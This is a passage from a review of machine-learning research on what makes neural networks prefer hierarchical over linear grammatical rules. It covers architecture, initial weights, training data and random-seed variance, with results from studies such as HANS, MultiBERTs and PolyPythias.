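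Larger differences remained when the new tasks were unlike those in meta-training. When meta-training used divisors up to 20 and the test used 21 to 40, every architecture failed, with errors above 50. Meta-learned weights could even do harm, as with an LSTM that received the numbers as bits, which had an error of 99 with meta-learned weights and 46 after ten steps from random weights. On Omniglot, meta-training only on ancient alphabets lowered the CNN's accuracy by about 5 points and the transformer's by 34. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a network must generalize far beyond its meta-training.

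Their results need care when applied to the choice between linear and hierarchical rules. The three tasks measure how well a network learns from few examples, and none tests a choice between two grammatical rules. Meta-SGD also learns the step sizes, so the improvement doesn't come from the starting weights alone. The starting weights also contain what the network learned from many related tasks, so one could attribute the improvement to the data from those tasks instead.

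But meta-learning has worked on linguistic rules. McCoy, Grant and Smolensky (2020), in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, used it to build chosen biases about syllable structure into a network's starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues report that the network could then learn new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture needed about 20,000 when it started from random weights.

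Ordinary earlier training passes on much less. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes such training as a "soft" inductive bias for later training, which suggests the same. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the effect on subject-verb agreement. They trained transformers first on text in which half the sentences came from a set rich in evidence for the hierarchical rule, then on English text without that evidence. They tested how often the networks preferred the grammatical sentence of a pair when another noun stood between subject and verb, where guessing gives 50%. With English in both stages, the networks scored 61.5%, against 56.0% for networks that had never had the evidence. The gain was 1.7 points when the first language was German and 0.5 when it was Japanese. When the two English stages used separate vocabularies, the bias did not transfer.

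Researchers have also moved biases from one architecture to another. Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, used the built-in bias of convolutional networks to set a transformer's initial weights, and their transformers then did as well as convolutional networks on small image datasets. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) cautions that training may not preserve a bias introduced this way. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, trained one network to match the internal activity of another, layer by layer, while learning its own task. Using an untrained convolutional network with random weights as the guide was enough to stop a fully connected network from overfitting immediately on object recognition, although the guided network's accuracy stayed low. The benefit remained when they removed the guide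 early, which they take as evidence that better starting weights exist for fully connected networks. This result is consistent with each view, since the bias came from one architecture but a different one could acquire it.

### What would separate the two views

Bencomo and colleagues' own data offer some support for the architecture view. Architectures that did well from random weights also tended to do best after meta-learning, as the CNN did on Omniglot and the LSTM did on arithmetic with bits. If good starting weights are easier to find for some architectures than for others, architecture still matters, though less directly. The tendency has exceptions, such as the transformer, which did much worse than the MLP on Omniglot from random weights but much better after meta-learning.

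Another reply is that the learner is more than its architecture. DuSell and Cotterell write that "a learning algorithm's bias always indicates a property of the learner", and a learning algorithm includes its objective and starting weights. On that reading, Ahuja and colleagues' results are compatible with Chomsky's argument and are evidence only against the narrower claim about architecture. The distinction also matters to engineers, who can often change the objective without changing the network.

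The remaining disagreement is about how much the architecture and the training objective each contribute, and existing experiments vary one while holding the other fixed. DuSell and Cotterell trained all their networks as language models, and adding a stack still made fully correct questions far more common. Ahuja and colleagues kept the network the same and changed the result by changing the loss. Neither factor explains why language-model transformers averaged about 75% on the original tense task in Ahuja and colleagues' study and 9% in DuSell and Cotterell's. The networks had 12 million parameters in one study and 200,000 in the other, and the studies also differed in training length and scoring.

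A direct test would train every architecture with every objective on the same data, at matched sizes and for the same length of time. The results would favour the architecture view if the ranking of architectures stayed the same under every objective, and the set-up view if all the architectures switched rules together when the objective changed. Important combinations are still missing, because McCoy and colleagues trained their tree-structured network only as a sequence-to-sequence model, and DuSell and Cotterell trained their stack models only as language models.

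For initial weights, the equivalent test would meta-train each architecture separately on artificial languages that follow the hierarchical rule and on ones that follow the linear rule, then give it ambiguous data. If meta-training could give every architecture either preference about as easily, architecture would matter little. The test would also have to include constructions absent from the meta-training languages, because Bencomo and colleagues' architectures differed most outside their meta-training data.

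## The view that training data sets the preference

Most of the experiments on English questions described so far trained networks on the same 100,000 examples, so they could not show how much the choice of examples affected the outcome. In *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs* (2025; first version released in December 2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis changed the examples while keeping the architecture, objective and hyperparameters fixed. They trained decoder-only transformers as language models for 300,000 steps, with six layers for question formation and four for tense. The main experiments used the same 50 seeds for every condition. They found that the data had a large effect on how often networks learned the hierarchical rule, but often did not determine which rule a particular network would learn.

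### Clauses inside the subject

A centre-embedded sentence has a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". A right-branching sentence has its extra clause at the end, as in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". In question formation, centre-embedded sentences appear only in the copying half of the training data.

Qin and colleagues built three training sets with the same questions but different copying examples. The first had none, the second had only right-branching ones and the third had only centre-embedded ones. Every network reached 100% in-distribution accuracy. All 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded copying examples, but most seeds learned it when all the copying examples were centre-embedded.

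They explain the result by what predicting the next word requires. In a right-branching sentence, the subject is close to its verb, so a model can match the two using neighbouring words. In a centre-embedded sentence, it has to retain the main subject across a clause that has its own verb and can vary in length, so tracking phrases is more efficient than tracking word order. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' finding that networks generalized hierarchically most often when they were trained to predict the statement as well as the question.

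The comparison between the three sets is weaker because the networks that saw only right-branching copies had probably not learned the linear rule for sentences whose subject has a clause inside it, and had no rule for them at all. These networks scored about 25% on the generalization set, which is close to guessing, whereas the linear rule would give 0%. When 1% of the copies were centre-embedded, the networks consistently scored 0%, so they did follow the linear rule. When all the copies were centre-embedded, replacing 1% of them with right-branching ones (500 of 100,000 sentences) was enough to lower the scores sharply.

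Tense reinflection allows a more direct test, because its main task can include centre-embedded sentences without revealing the rule, as long as the nouns are all singular or all plural. Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%. The remaining sentences had a prepositional phrase between the subject and its verb, as in "my zebra by the yaks swam", though the paper calls these right-branching too. With 5% centre-embedded sentences, most seeds scored below chance on test sentences with prepositional phrases and near chance on those with clauses. By 50%, most seeds got both kinds right. Separating the subject from its verb was therefore not enough to produce the hierarchical rule, and the clause's own verb seems to matter.

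The kind of clause mattered less. In "the keys that unlock the cabinet", the keys are also the subject of the clause, while in "the keys that the bear uses" they are its object. Across 30 seeds, the two kinds worked equally well for questions. The first kind worked better for tense, but networks trained mostly on the second kind still favoured the hierarchical rule.

These results bear on Chomsky's argument, because a child who never hears a disambiguating question may still hear statements with clauses inside the subject. Qin and colleagues cite the linguist David Lightfoot, who held that simple examples of a rule are enough if the rest of the input is rich. Qin and colleagues' networks learned the hierarchical rule from simple questions, but only when the training data also included more complex statements.

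### Stable and unstable runs

Qin and colleagues also tracked how the generalization score moved during training. They tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured instability by total variation, the average size of the change from one test to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

Acc_t is accuracy on the generalization set at test t, and |T| is the number of changes. The following runs are made up to illustrate the measure. Each has five tests and so four changes.

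| Made-up run | Accuracy at each test | Sum of changes | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 100% | 100 | 25 points |
| Repeated swings | 0%, 80%, 10%, 90%, 100% | 240 | 60 points |
| No change | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 points |

The first two runs start and end at the same scores, but the second has more than twice the total variation. A real run of 300,000 steps has about 150 changes, so a single rise from 0% to 100% adds only about 0.7 points to the total variation, however sudden it is. A high value therefore means that the score went up and down repeatedly.

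Qin and colleagues then trained 50 seeds on each of five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching copies. In every mixture, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, and the runs that ended in between were unstable. A network scores 0% or 100% when it applies one rule throughout, while a score of 60% means that it follows the hierarchical rule for only some sentences. No training question penalizes either choice, so further updates to the weights can easily change which sentences follow which rule. In-distribution accuracy stayed smooth in all these runs, but some generalization scores kept swinging even as the learning rate fell.

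This also suggests why identical settings can produce both outcomes. Centre-embedded copies favour the hierarchical rule and right-branching copies favour the linear one. When nearly all the copies are of one kind, most seeds end with the same rule. When the copies are mixed, the data support both rules, and the initial weights and the order of examples can decide which one the network learns. The data then determine the success probability, which is the share of seeds that end with the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues think the same competition causes structural grokking, since networks trained without mixed data learned one rule or the other directly.

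Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) repeated the mixture experiment with 80 seeds per condition and 600,000 steps. When 10% of the copies were centre-embedded, some seeds scored 0% and others scored between 80% and 100%. This two-cluster pattern also appears in other tasks. As the share of centre-embedded copies rose, more seeds fell into the higher-scoring, hierarchical cluster, but some still learned the linear rule even when all the copies were centre-embedded. Zhao and colleagues suspect that those copies were not varied enough.

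### How many sentence structures

Qin and colleagues measured variety by counting different syntax trees, the diagrams of how words group into phrases. "My walrus does move" and "Your zebra does swim" have the same tree, so including both adds no variety. They held the data at 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded copies and changed only the number of different trees among the copies.

With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the networks followed neither rule consistently. Networks trained on a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with the same or a similar structure and guessed on the most different ones, which suggests they had memorized structures. With 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. The finding that stable runs end at 0% or 100% therefore holds only when the data are varied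 enough to prevent memorization.

They repeated the experiment with copies that were 99% right-branching and varied the number of distinct trees only in the remaining 1%, the sentences that favour the hierarchical rule. The same three stages appeared, but with many trees the networks reliably learned the linear rule. Their explanation is that variety stops a network from memorizing structures and pushes it towards a general rule, while the most common kind of sentence determines which rule it learns.

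### Child-directed speech and encyclopedia text

These sentences came from an artificial grammar, with a vocabulary of 72 words and symbols. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, tested the effect of natural text. They first trained encoder-decoder transformers to fill in missing stretches of text (pre-training), using either 5 million words of transcribed speech to children or about 10 million words of Wikipedia. They then trained them on the ambiguous question data and scored the first word on the generalization set. These are the averages for networks that differ only in depth:

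| Layers in the encoder and in the decoder | Child-directed speech | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Child-directed speech gave the highest accuracy in all eight network shapes that Mueller and Linzen tried, by 16 to 55 points. With the best shape, 5 million words of it raised accuracy well above 50%. Web text and Simple Wikipedia, which uses easier vocabulary and sentences, needed 100 million words to reach that level, and ordinary Wikipedia needed a billion. Adding the child-directed speech to 100 million words of other text did not help. Accuracy went from 27% to 20% with Wikipedia and from 67% to 60% with web text, but they do not consider these changes significant.

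Each network had only one pre-training run, so the five seeds per result cover only the second stage of training. A lead in all eight shapes is unlikely to be chance, but the length of pre-training favoured child-directed speech. It was set to 130,000 steps because networks trained on that speech did best on these tasks at that point, and the same length was used for Wikipedia. The billion-word runs also used batches eight times as large as those in the other runs, so they differ in more than the amount of text.

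Mueller and Linzen suggest that simpler words and sentences make syntax easier to learn, but Qin and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since more complex sentences led their models to the hierarchical rule. One possible explanation is that speech to children contains many questions. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) found that questions make up 40% of their English sample of such speech. They trained transformers on it and on equal amounts of Wikipedia, then checked whether the models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. On one general English test, next-word predictors scored 76% after child-directed speech and 69% after Wikipedia, and part of this difference came from constructions involving questions. On subject-verb agreement, models scored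 higher after Wikipedia in English (71% to 60%), French (80% to 64%) and German (81% to 69%). Padovani and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Yedetore and colleagues, in which LSTMs and transformers trained on child-directed speech learned the linear rule for questions. The advantage of child-directed speech therefore depends on the test and the training method.

### The same data with different architectures

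Those who attribute the preference to architecture can accept that data matter but argue that networks of different designs learn different rules from the same data. DuSell and Cotterell point out that for any training set, one could construct a learner that ignores any hints in it. Their five transformer designs, all trained on the same questions, scored between 33% and 86% on the first word.

Li and colleagues found a similar split in the parentheses task, where the competing rules are proper nesting and equal counts. Every LSTM scored above 60% for the nesting rule. The transformers formed two main groups, one near 0% and a smaller one around 90%. Of the 66 transformers that scored exactly 0%, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two. Changing only the order of the examples or only the initial weights could move a network's score by more than 90 points. The LSTMs also had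 about 250,000 parameters, while the transformers had at most 153,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The result also doesn't show that LSTMs favour hierarchy in general, because McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs nearly always followed the linear rule on questions.

Depth also changed the outcome in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, even with the same training data. With 90% centre-embedded copies, three-layer transformers formed a single cluster around 70%, while six-layer transformers split into a large group at 100% and a small one at 0%. Only the six-layer networks tended to apply one rule consistently.

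In Mueller and Linzen's results, data and architecture interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. Going from two layers to eight raised accuracy by 24 points for models trained on child-directed speech and by 38 points for models trained on Wikipedia.

### An experiment that would separate their shares

Separating the contributions of data and architecture requires a crossed design, in which every architecture trains on every data mixture with many seeds. For question formation, one could use four architectures (an LSTM, a shallow transformer, a deep transformer and a transformer with a stack), five shares of centre-embedded copies from 1% to 99%, and 50 seeds per combination, for a total of 1,000 runs. The objective, network size, training length and amount of tuning would stay the same. The design leaves out 0% because networks trained without any centre-embedded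 examples tend to guess.

If p is the success probability for one combination of architecture and mixture, a standard statistical model for the results is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + A + D + I

where μ is the overall level, A the effect of the architecture, D the effect of the data mixture and I their interaction. If I is small, the sizes of A and D can be compared directly. If it is large, the architecture has no single share, because its effect changes with the data. The shares also depend on the range tested. Mixtures from 1% to 99% will make data look more important than mixtures from 40% to 60%.

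Nobody appears to have published this full design for question formation. Zhao and colleagues had enough seeds, but they varied the mixture and the depth one at a time. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) fully crosses three image classifiers with three datasets, with 50 runs per combination (450 in all). But it measures ordinary test accuracy, and each classifier has its own training recipe, so the effect of architecture includes the effect of the recipe.

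The closest crossing on natural text comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained transformers and LSTMs on child-style text and on Wikipedia with three seeds each. For question formation, they measured how often a model found the correct question more probable than the one that the linear rule produces, where guessing gives 50%:

| Training text | Transformer, child-style | Transformer, Wikipedia | LSTM, child-style | LSTM, Wikipedia |
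|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 55.0% | 61.0% | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| 100 million words | 51.9% | 60.4% | 45.1% | 53.8% |

Accuracy on question formation was higher with Wikipedia than with child-style text at 10 million words, 100 million words and the two sizes in between, although Yang and colleagues write that child-style text was better. With 100 million words, switching to Wikipedia raised accuracy by almost 9 points for either architecture, and switching from an LSTM to a transformer raised it by almost 7 points on either text, so data and architecture had effects of similar size and almost no interaction. With 10 million words, the transformer gained 6 points from Wikipedia and the LSTM gained less than 3. Standard deviations between seeds were often 1 to 3 points, so three seeds are too few to establish whether that difference is an interaction or chance.

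## How much results differ between random seeds

Networks with the same architecture and training data can end up following different rules, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' question-formation runs. One explanation is that each architecture has a preference and the seed adds noise, so the average over enough seeds would reveal the preference. The other is that some architectures have no single preference on a given dataset, so different runs learn different rules. Scores would form one cluster in the first case and two or more in the second. Researchers have found both patterns. Scores usually form one narrow cluster on test examples that resemble the training data, but often don't on examples where competing rules disagree.

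### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google pre-trained to fill in missing words. Researchers usually fine-tune it by adding a small output layer and continuing the training on a particular task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights, and the runs differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

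All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Pairs of networks gave the same label to 93.1% of these examples on average.

The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that uses the shortcut answers that it does. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. These are the results for all five kinds of pair on which the shortcut fails:

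| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment", so guessing gives 50%. The mean is below 50% in every row, which suggests that BERT preferred the shortcut on this data. Every network preferred it on passives. On the other four kinds, the seed changed how far a network departed from the shortcut, and a few networks mostly avoided it. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can lead to many different sets of weights that fit the data equally well, so small differences at the start determine which set a network ends up with. They suggest stronger inductive biases or more varied training data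 as remedies.

Earlier experiments had found similar variation in networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 networks to replace symbols with other symbols. All scored above 99% on the in-distribution test, but their scores on the most variable out-of-distribution test ranged from almost 0% to over 90%.

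Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 5,000 recurrent networks on lookup tables, which pair each short string with another string. The networks had to apply two tables in a row, including in combinations absent from the training data. Most failed, but a small share with the same architecture partly succeeded. Training many networks can show that an architecture is able to learn a rule, but the architecture's bias concerns how often its networks do so, which was rare here.

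### Why the data cannot choose

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The paper gives examples from language, medical imaging, genomics and the prediction of patients' risks from health records.

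Suppose that two networks, f and g, give the same answer to every input that the training distribution D can produce. Then their expected losses are equal:

L_D(f) = E_(x,y)∼D [ℓ(f(x), y)] = L_D(g)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and E is the average over examples from D. A validation set also comes from D, so f and g score the same on it, however large it is. Choosing between them by validation loss therefore can't favour the one that behaves better on other inputs.

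Natural text is seldom perfectly ambiguous between two rules, but a little evidence may not help much. If one validation example in 1,000 separates the rules, a network that follows the wrong one loses at most 0.1 points of accuracy, whereas the 100 BERT networks differed by up to 1.2 points. All of them mislabelled 526 of the 9,815 validation examples, including some pairs that share many words but have no entailment. These pairs were evidence against the shortcut, but too weak to separate the networks.

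Underspecification differs from consistent failure on unfamiliar inputs. Training BERT with more seeds would have produced a much better network on swapped subjects and objects, where scores varied between seeds, but not on passives, where scores were bad with every seed.

### Two clusters

BERT's scores were spread out, but some tasks divide the seeds into clear successes and failures. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from hundreds of seeds on two tasks that test length generalization, which is success on inputs longer than any in training:

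- In counting, the network received two numbers and had to write out every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers and test sequences had 60. There were 250 seeds for each network size.
- In addition, the numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. The digits came in a format known to help transformers. There were 200 seeds for each size.

At many sizes the networks formed one cluster of high scores and one of low scores, a bimodal outcome. This bears on a long-running dispute about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Researchers usually train one network per size, so they see one draw from each distribution. If p is the success probability, a_s the average accuracy of successful runs and a_f that of failed runs, then

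mean accuracy = p · a_s + (1 − p) · a_f

With made-up values of 90% for a_s and 0% for a_f, a steady rise in p looks like this:

| Network size | Success probability | Most common score | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| Medium | 40% | 0% | 36% |
| Large | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Very large | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Someone who trained one network per size would most likely see no ability in the two smaller networks and a strong one in the two larger ones, even though the probability of learning it had not changed abruptly. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on an addition task, where they counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually with size, except for a jump between two and three layers, while the most common score changed abruptly.

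They checked whether the clusters came from exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. A continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, still showed two clusters.

Architecture still mattered. Counting networks with one layer never succeeded at length 60, whatever their width or seed, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Among deeper networks, architecture changed the probability of success. Over some range of widths, wider counting networks had lower average accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

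Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter model. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near 0%. At 10%, the runs formed one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no cluster near 0% when exam questions made up 10% of the mixture.

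Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so a score near 0% means that the network did not produce a valid option. The clusters therefore mainly separate runs that had learned the answer format from runs that had not, and provide little evidence about knowledge or grammatical rules. The runs also shared nearly all their starting weights, so they can't show how much 80 complete pre-training runs would differ. But the training loss formed one smooth cluster, so an experimenter watching only that curve would not have noticed the split.

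### Lucky seeds on ordinary test data

The strongest evidence that seeds matter little comes from image classification. Jordan (2023, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 60,000 seeds for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the best and worst seeds differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy.

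To find out whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so their higher scores on the first half came mostly from which images it contained.

The reason is that the networks made nearly independent errors. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two events were unrelated, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. With independent errors, the variance in test accuracy between seeds is

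(1/n²) Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i)

where n is the number of test images and ε_i is the share of networks that get image i wrong. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against a measured 0.149. Jordan estimates that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.033 points. After four passes instead of 64, the figure was 0.52, so the result holds for networks trained to convergence.

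The same formula helps explain how Jordan's result and the BERT result can both be right. Two BERT networks gave different labels to 6.9% of the validation examples. The chance that one of two networks is right about an example and the other wrong is 2ε_i(1 − ε_i), so the average of ε_i(1 − ε_i) can be at most 3.45%. If errors on the 9,815 examples were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy would be at most 0.19 points, and 100 runs would typically span up to about 0.9 points. The actual span was 1.2 points, so most of it could be sampling noise.

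Independent errors explain almost none of the variation between seeds on the swapped sentences. HANS has 1,000 pairs of each kind, and ε_i(1 − ε_i) is never more than 0.25, so independent errors could give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, but the measured one was 17. A BERT network that got one swapped pair wrong tended to get others wrong too, as one would expect if it were applying a rule. When errors are linked like this, adding more test sentences does not remove the differences between seeds.

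Jordan names two exceptions to the CIFAR-10 result. The first is unstable training. Over 1,000 fine-tunings on a paraphrase task, the estimated standard deviation of underlying accuracy was 2.08 points for the larger version of BERT and 0.21 for the smaller version. The second is a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, this standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. The sketch figure is still far below BERT's 17 points, so unfamiliar test images don't by themselves make seeds diverge widely. The largest differences arise on tests where competing rules give opposite answers.

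### Vision tasks and certified robustness

Seeds can split networks into clusters outside language too. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took CLIP models, which had learned to match images with captions, and fine-tuned them to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. A transformer fine-tuned on irregular outlines had a median accuracy above 95% on three other kinds of object, such as photographs of everyday things. Of the five seeds behind that median, four were almost perfect and one was much worse on all three tests. The best convolutional network had two poor seeds out of five. Since every run began from the same pre-trained weights, Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the training examples.

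The medians do not show these failures, and five runs give only a rough estimate of how common they are. One failure in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found that certified robustness can vary far more between seeds than accuracy does. An image classifier is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no change to the pixels below a set size would alter its answer. Le and Cao trained ten networks with different seeds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried to certify each on 100 images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points between seeds. The share of images certified had a standard deviation of 28.9 points at the most variable setting, around a mean of 54.3%. They also surveyed 11 papers that propose ways to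 increase certified robustness. The largest improvement reported was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

The contrast between the two standard deviations somewhat overstates the effect. Training stopped when a network reached 99.4% test accuracy, which forces the accuracies to be close together. The proof program was also limited to five minutes per image, so a network may be robust on some images that the program did not certify in time.

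Le and Cao repeated Jordan's split-half test with 50 images in each half. On MNIST, seeds that did well on one half almost always did well on the other, with correlations of about 0.96 or more. On a task of detecting frost in photographs of the Martian surface, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was also smaller for Mars, between 4.9 and 6.3 points at all but one setting. If outcomes on the 100 images were independent, the standard deviation could still be as high as 5 points, so much of the Mars variation may be sampling noise, while the MNIST variation reflects real differences between networks.

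### Repeating the pre-training

The BERT experiment kept the pre-trained weights fixed, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pre-training would increase the variation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT from 25 seeds. On top of several of these models they built a system that decides whom a pronoun refers to, trained it five times per model, and measured how closely its decisions followed gender stereotypes about occupations. The models' average bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with about 0.05 when the researchers used resampling to estimate what it would have been if the pre-training seed made no difference. The pre-training seed therefore added variation beyond that from the later training.

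On general benchmarks, the pre-training seed usually matters less. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, with different initial weights but the same data order. The standard deviation between seeds was below one point on most of their 13 benchmarks. It was largest, at 2.15 points, on a benchmark with only 100 questions, as expected if much of the variation were sampling noise.

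van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent apart from two of the largest models, whose training loss had spiked. But the seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Similar accuracies therefore came from partly different sets of correct answers.

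By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that eight models with 1.3 billion parameters differed strongly on several benchmarks, even when all were trained on the data in the same order. Those models were smaller than Madaan and colleagues' and were trained on about half as much text.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) appears to have the largest recent set of pre-training runs that differ only in their seed, with 278. Each run trained a small six-layer transformer on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so the network could learn the map only from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In fine-tuning, the four cities were either all in the Americas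 or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two regions.

The final pre-training losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Most runs (216) scored below 20.5%, which Yang and Park treat as failure. Only 15 scored 30% or more, and only two of those were among the 27 runs with the lowest pre-training loss. Choosing the run with the lowest loss would therefore have been little better than choosing at random.

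Randomness in fine-tuning, the second stage of training, explains little of this variation. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks with 14 new seeds each, only those near the borderline of success changed much. They also trained two poor networks to match the internal activity of a good one, and these scored 28% and 27% after fine-tuning. Training them to match the good network's outputs instead left them at 7%.

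Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten. A run's score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other weights, so good initial weights alone did not explain the good runs. In this small setting, most seeds led to the same poor outcome, but a few produced networks that stayed better at the task.

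### Whether scale shrinks the spread

Larger models do become more alike in their ordinary predictions, though slowly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared separately trained models of the same size. They measured disagreement by how much the loss falls when the models' predictions are pooled, which is zero if the models agree. Across several model families, disagreement followed

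disagreement ∝ N^(−γ)

where N is the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. For Pythia, the family that PolyPythias extends, γ was 0.138, so a model ten times as large has about 27% less disagreement, and halving the disagreement takes roughly 150 times as many parameters. Disagreement was larger on specialized material such as chess games and computer-checked proofs, but it shrank with size there too.

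Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five PolyPythias seeds at each model size through training. The seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply as they began to use context, although all kept improving. Later, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest did not. The seeds continued to differ most on rare words and on content words such as nouns. Common words make up much of an average over text, so agreement on them can hide differences on the rarer cases that distinguish two rules.

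*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used three seeds. For models trained on randomly selected text, the standard deviation between training seeds was about 0.4 to 0.6 points at 1.34 billion parameters and below 0.1 at 3.33 billion. Variation from changing the random selection of text was higher at the larger size, at 0.45 points compared with 0.26. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation.

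Two other studies tested whether it helps to train first on artificial languages of nested brackets, which could teach a network about hierarchy. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that for models with 3 billion parameters, the gain on general benchmarks was between 1.7 and 1.9 points for all three seeds. The effect on a test of English grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so an experiment with one seed could have found either a loss or a gain. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports high variance between three identical runs, in its larger models as well as its smallest.

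Where runs either succeed or fail, scale need not shrink the spread at all. If results fall into two tight clusters, the standard deviation between seeds is about

(a_s − a_f) · √(p(1 − p))

The spread between seeds is largest when p, the probability that a run succeeds, is one half, and it falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. If a larger network raises p from near zero to one half, the spread grows, and it becomes small again only when success is nearly certain. Zhao and colleagues' counting networks reached that point at the greatest widths and depths, where the cluster of failed runs disappeared, but their addition networks did not.

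Madaan and colleagues' ten models are the largest in these repeated runs, but they were tested only on standard benchmarks. Nobody appears to have tested which of several competing rules many separately pre-trained models of that size learn, so it is unknown whether large models agree on a rule as closely as they agree on benchmark scores.

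## How long to train before judging

Most of the scores so far were measured only once in each run, either after a fixed number of steps or when early stopping ended training. If a network changes rules during training, the rule a researcher attributes to its architecture can depend on when the network was tested. For example, two papers on transformers and English questions reported the linear rule, while a third reported the hierarchical rule after much longer training.

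### From linear to hierarchical transformers

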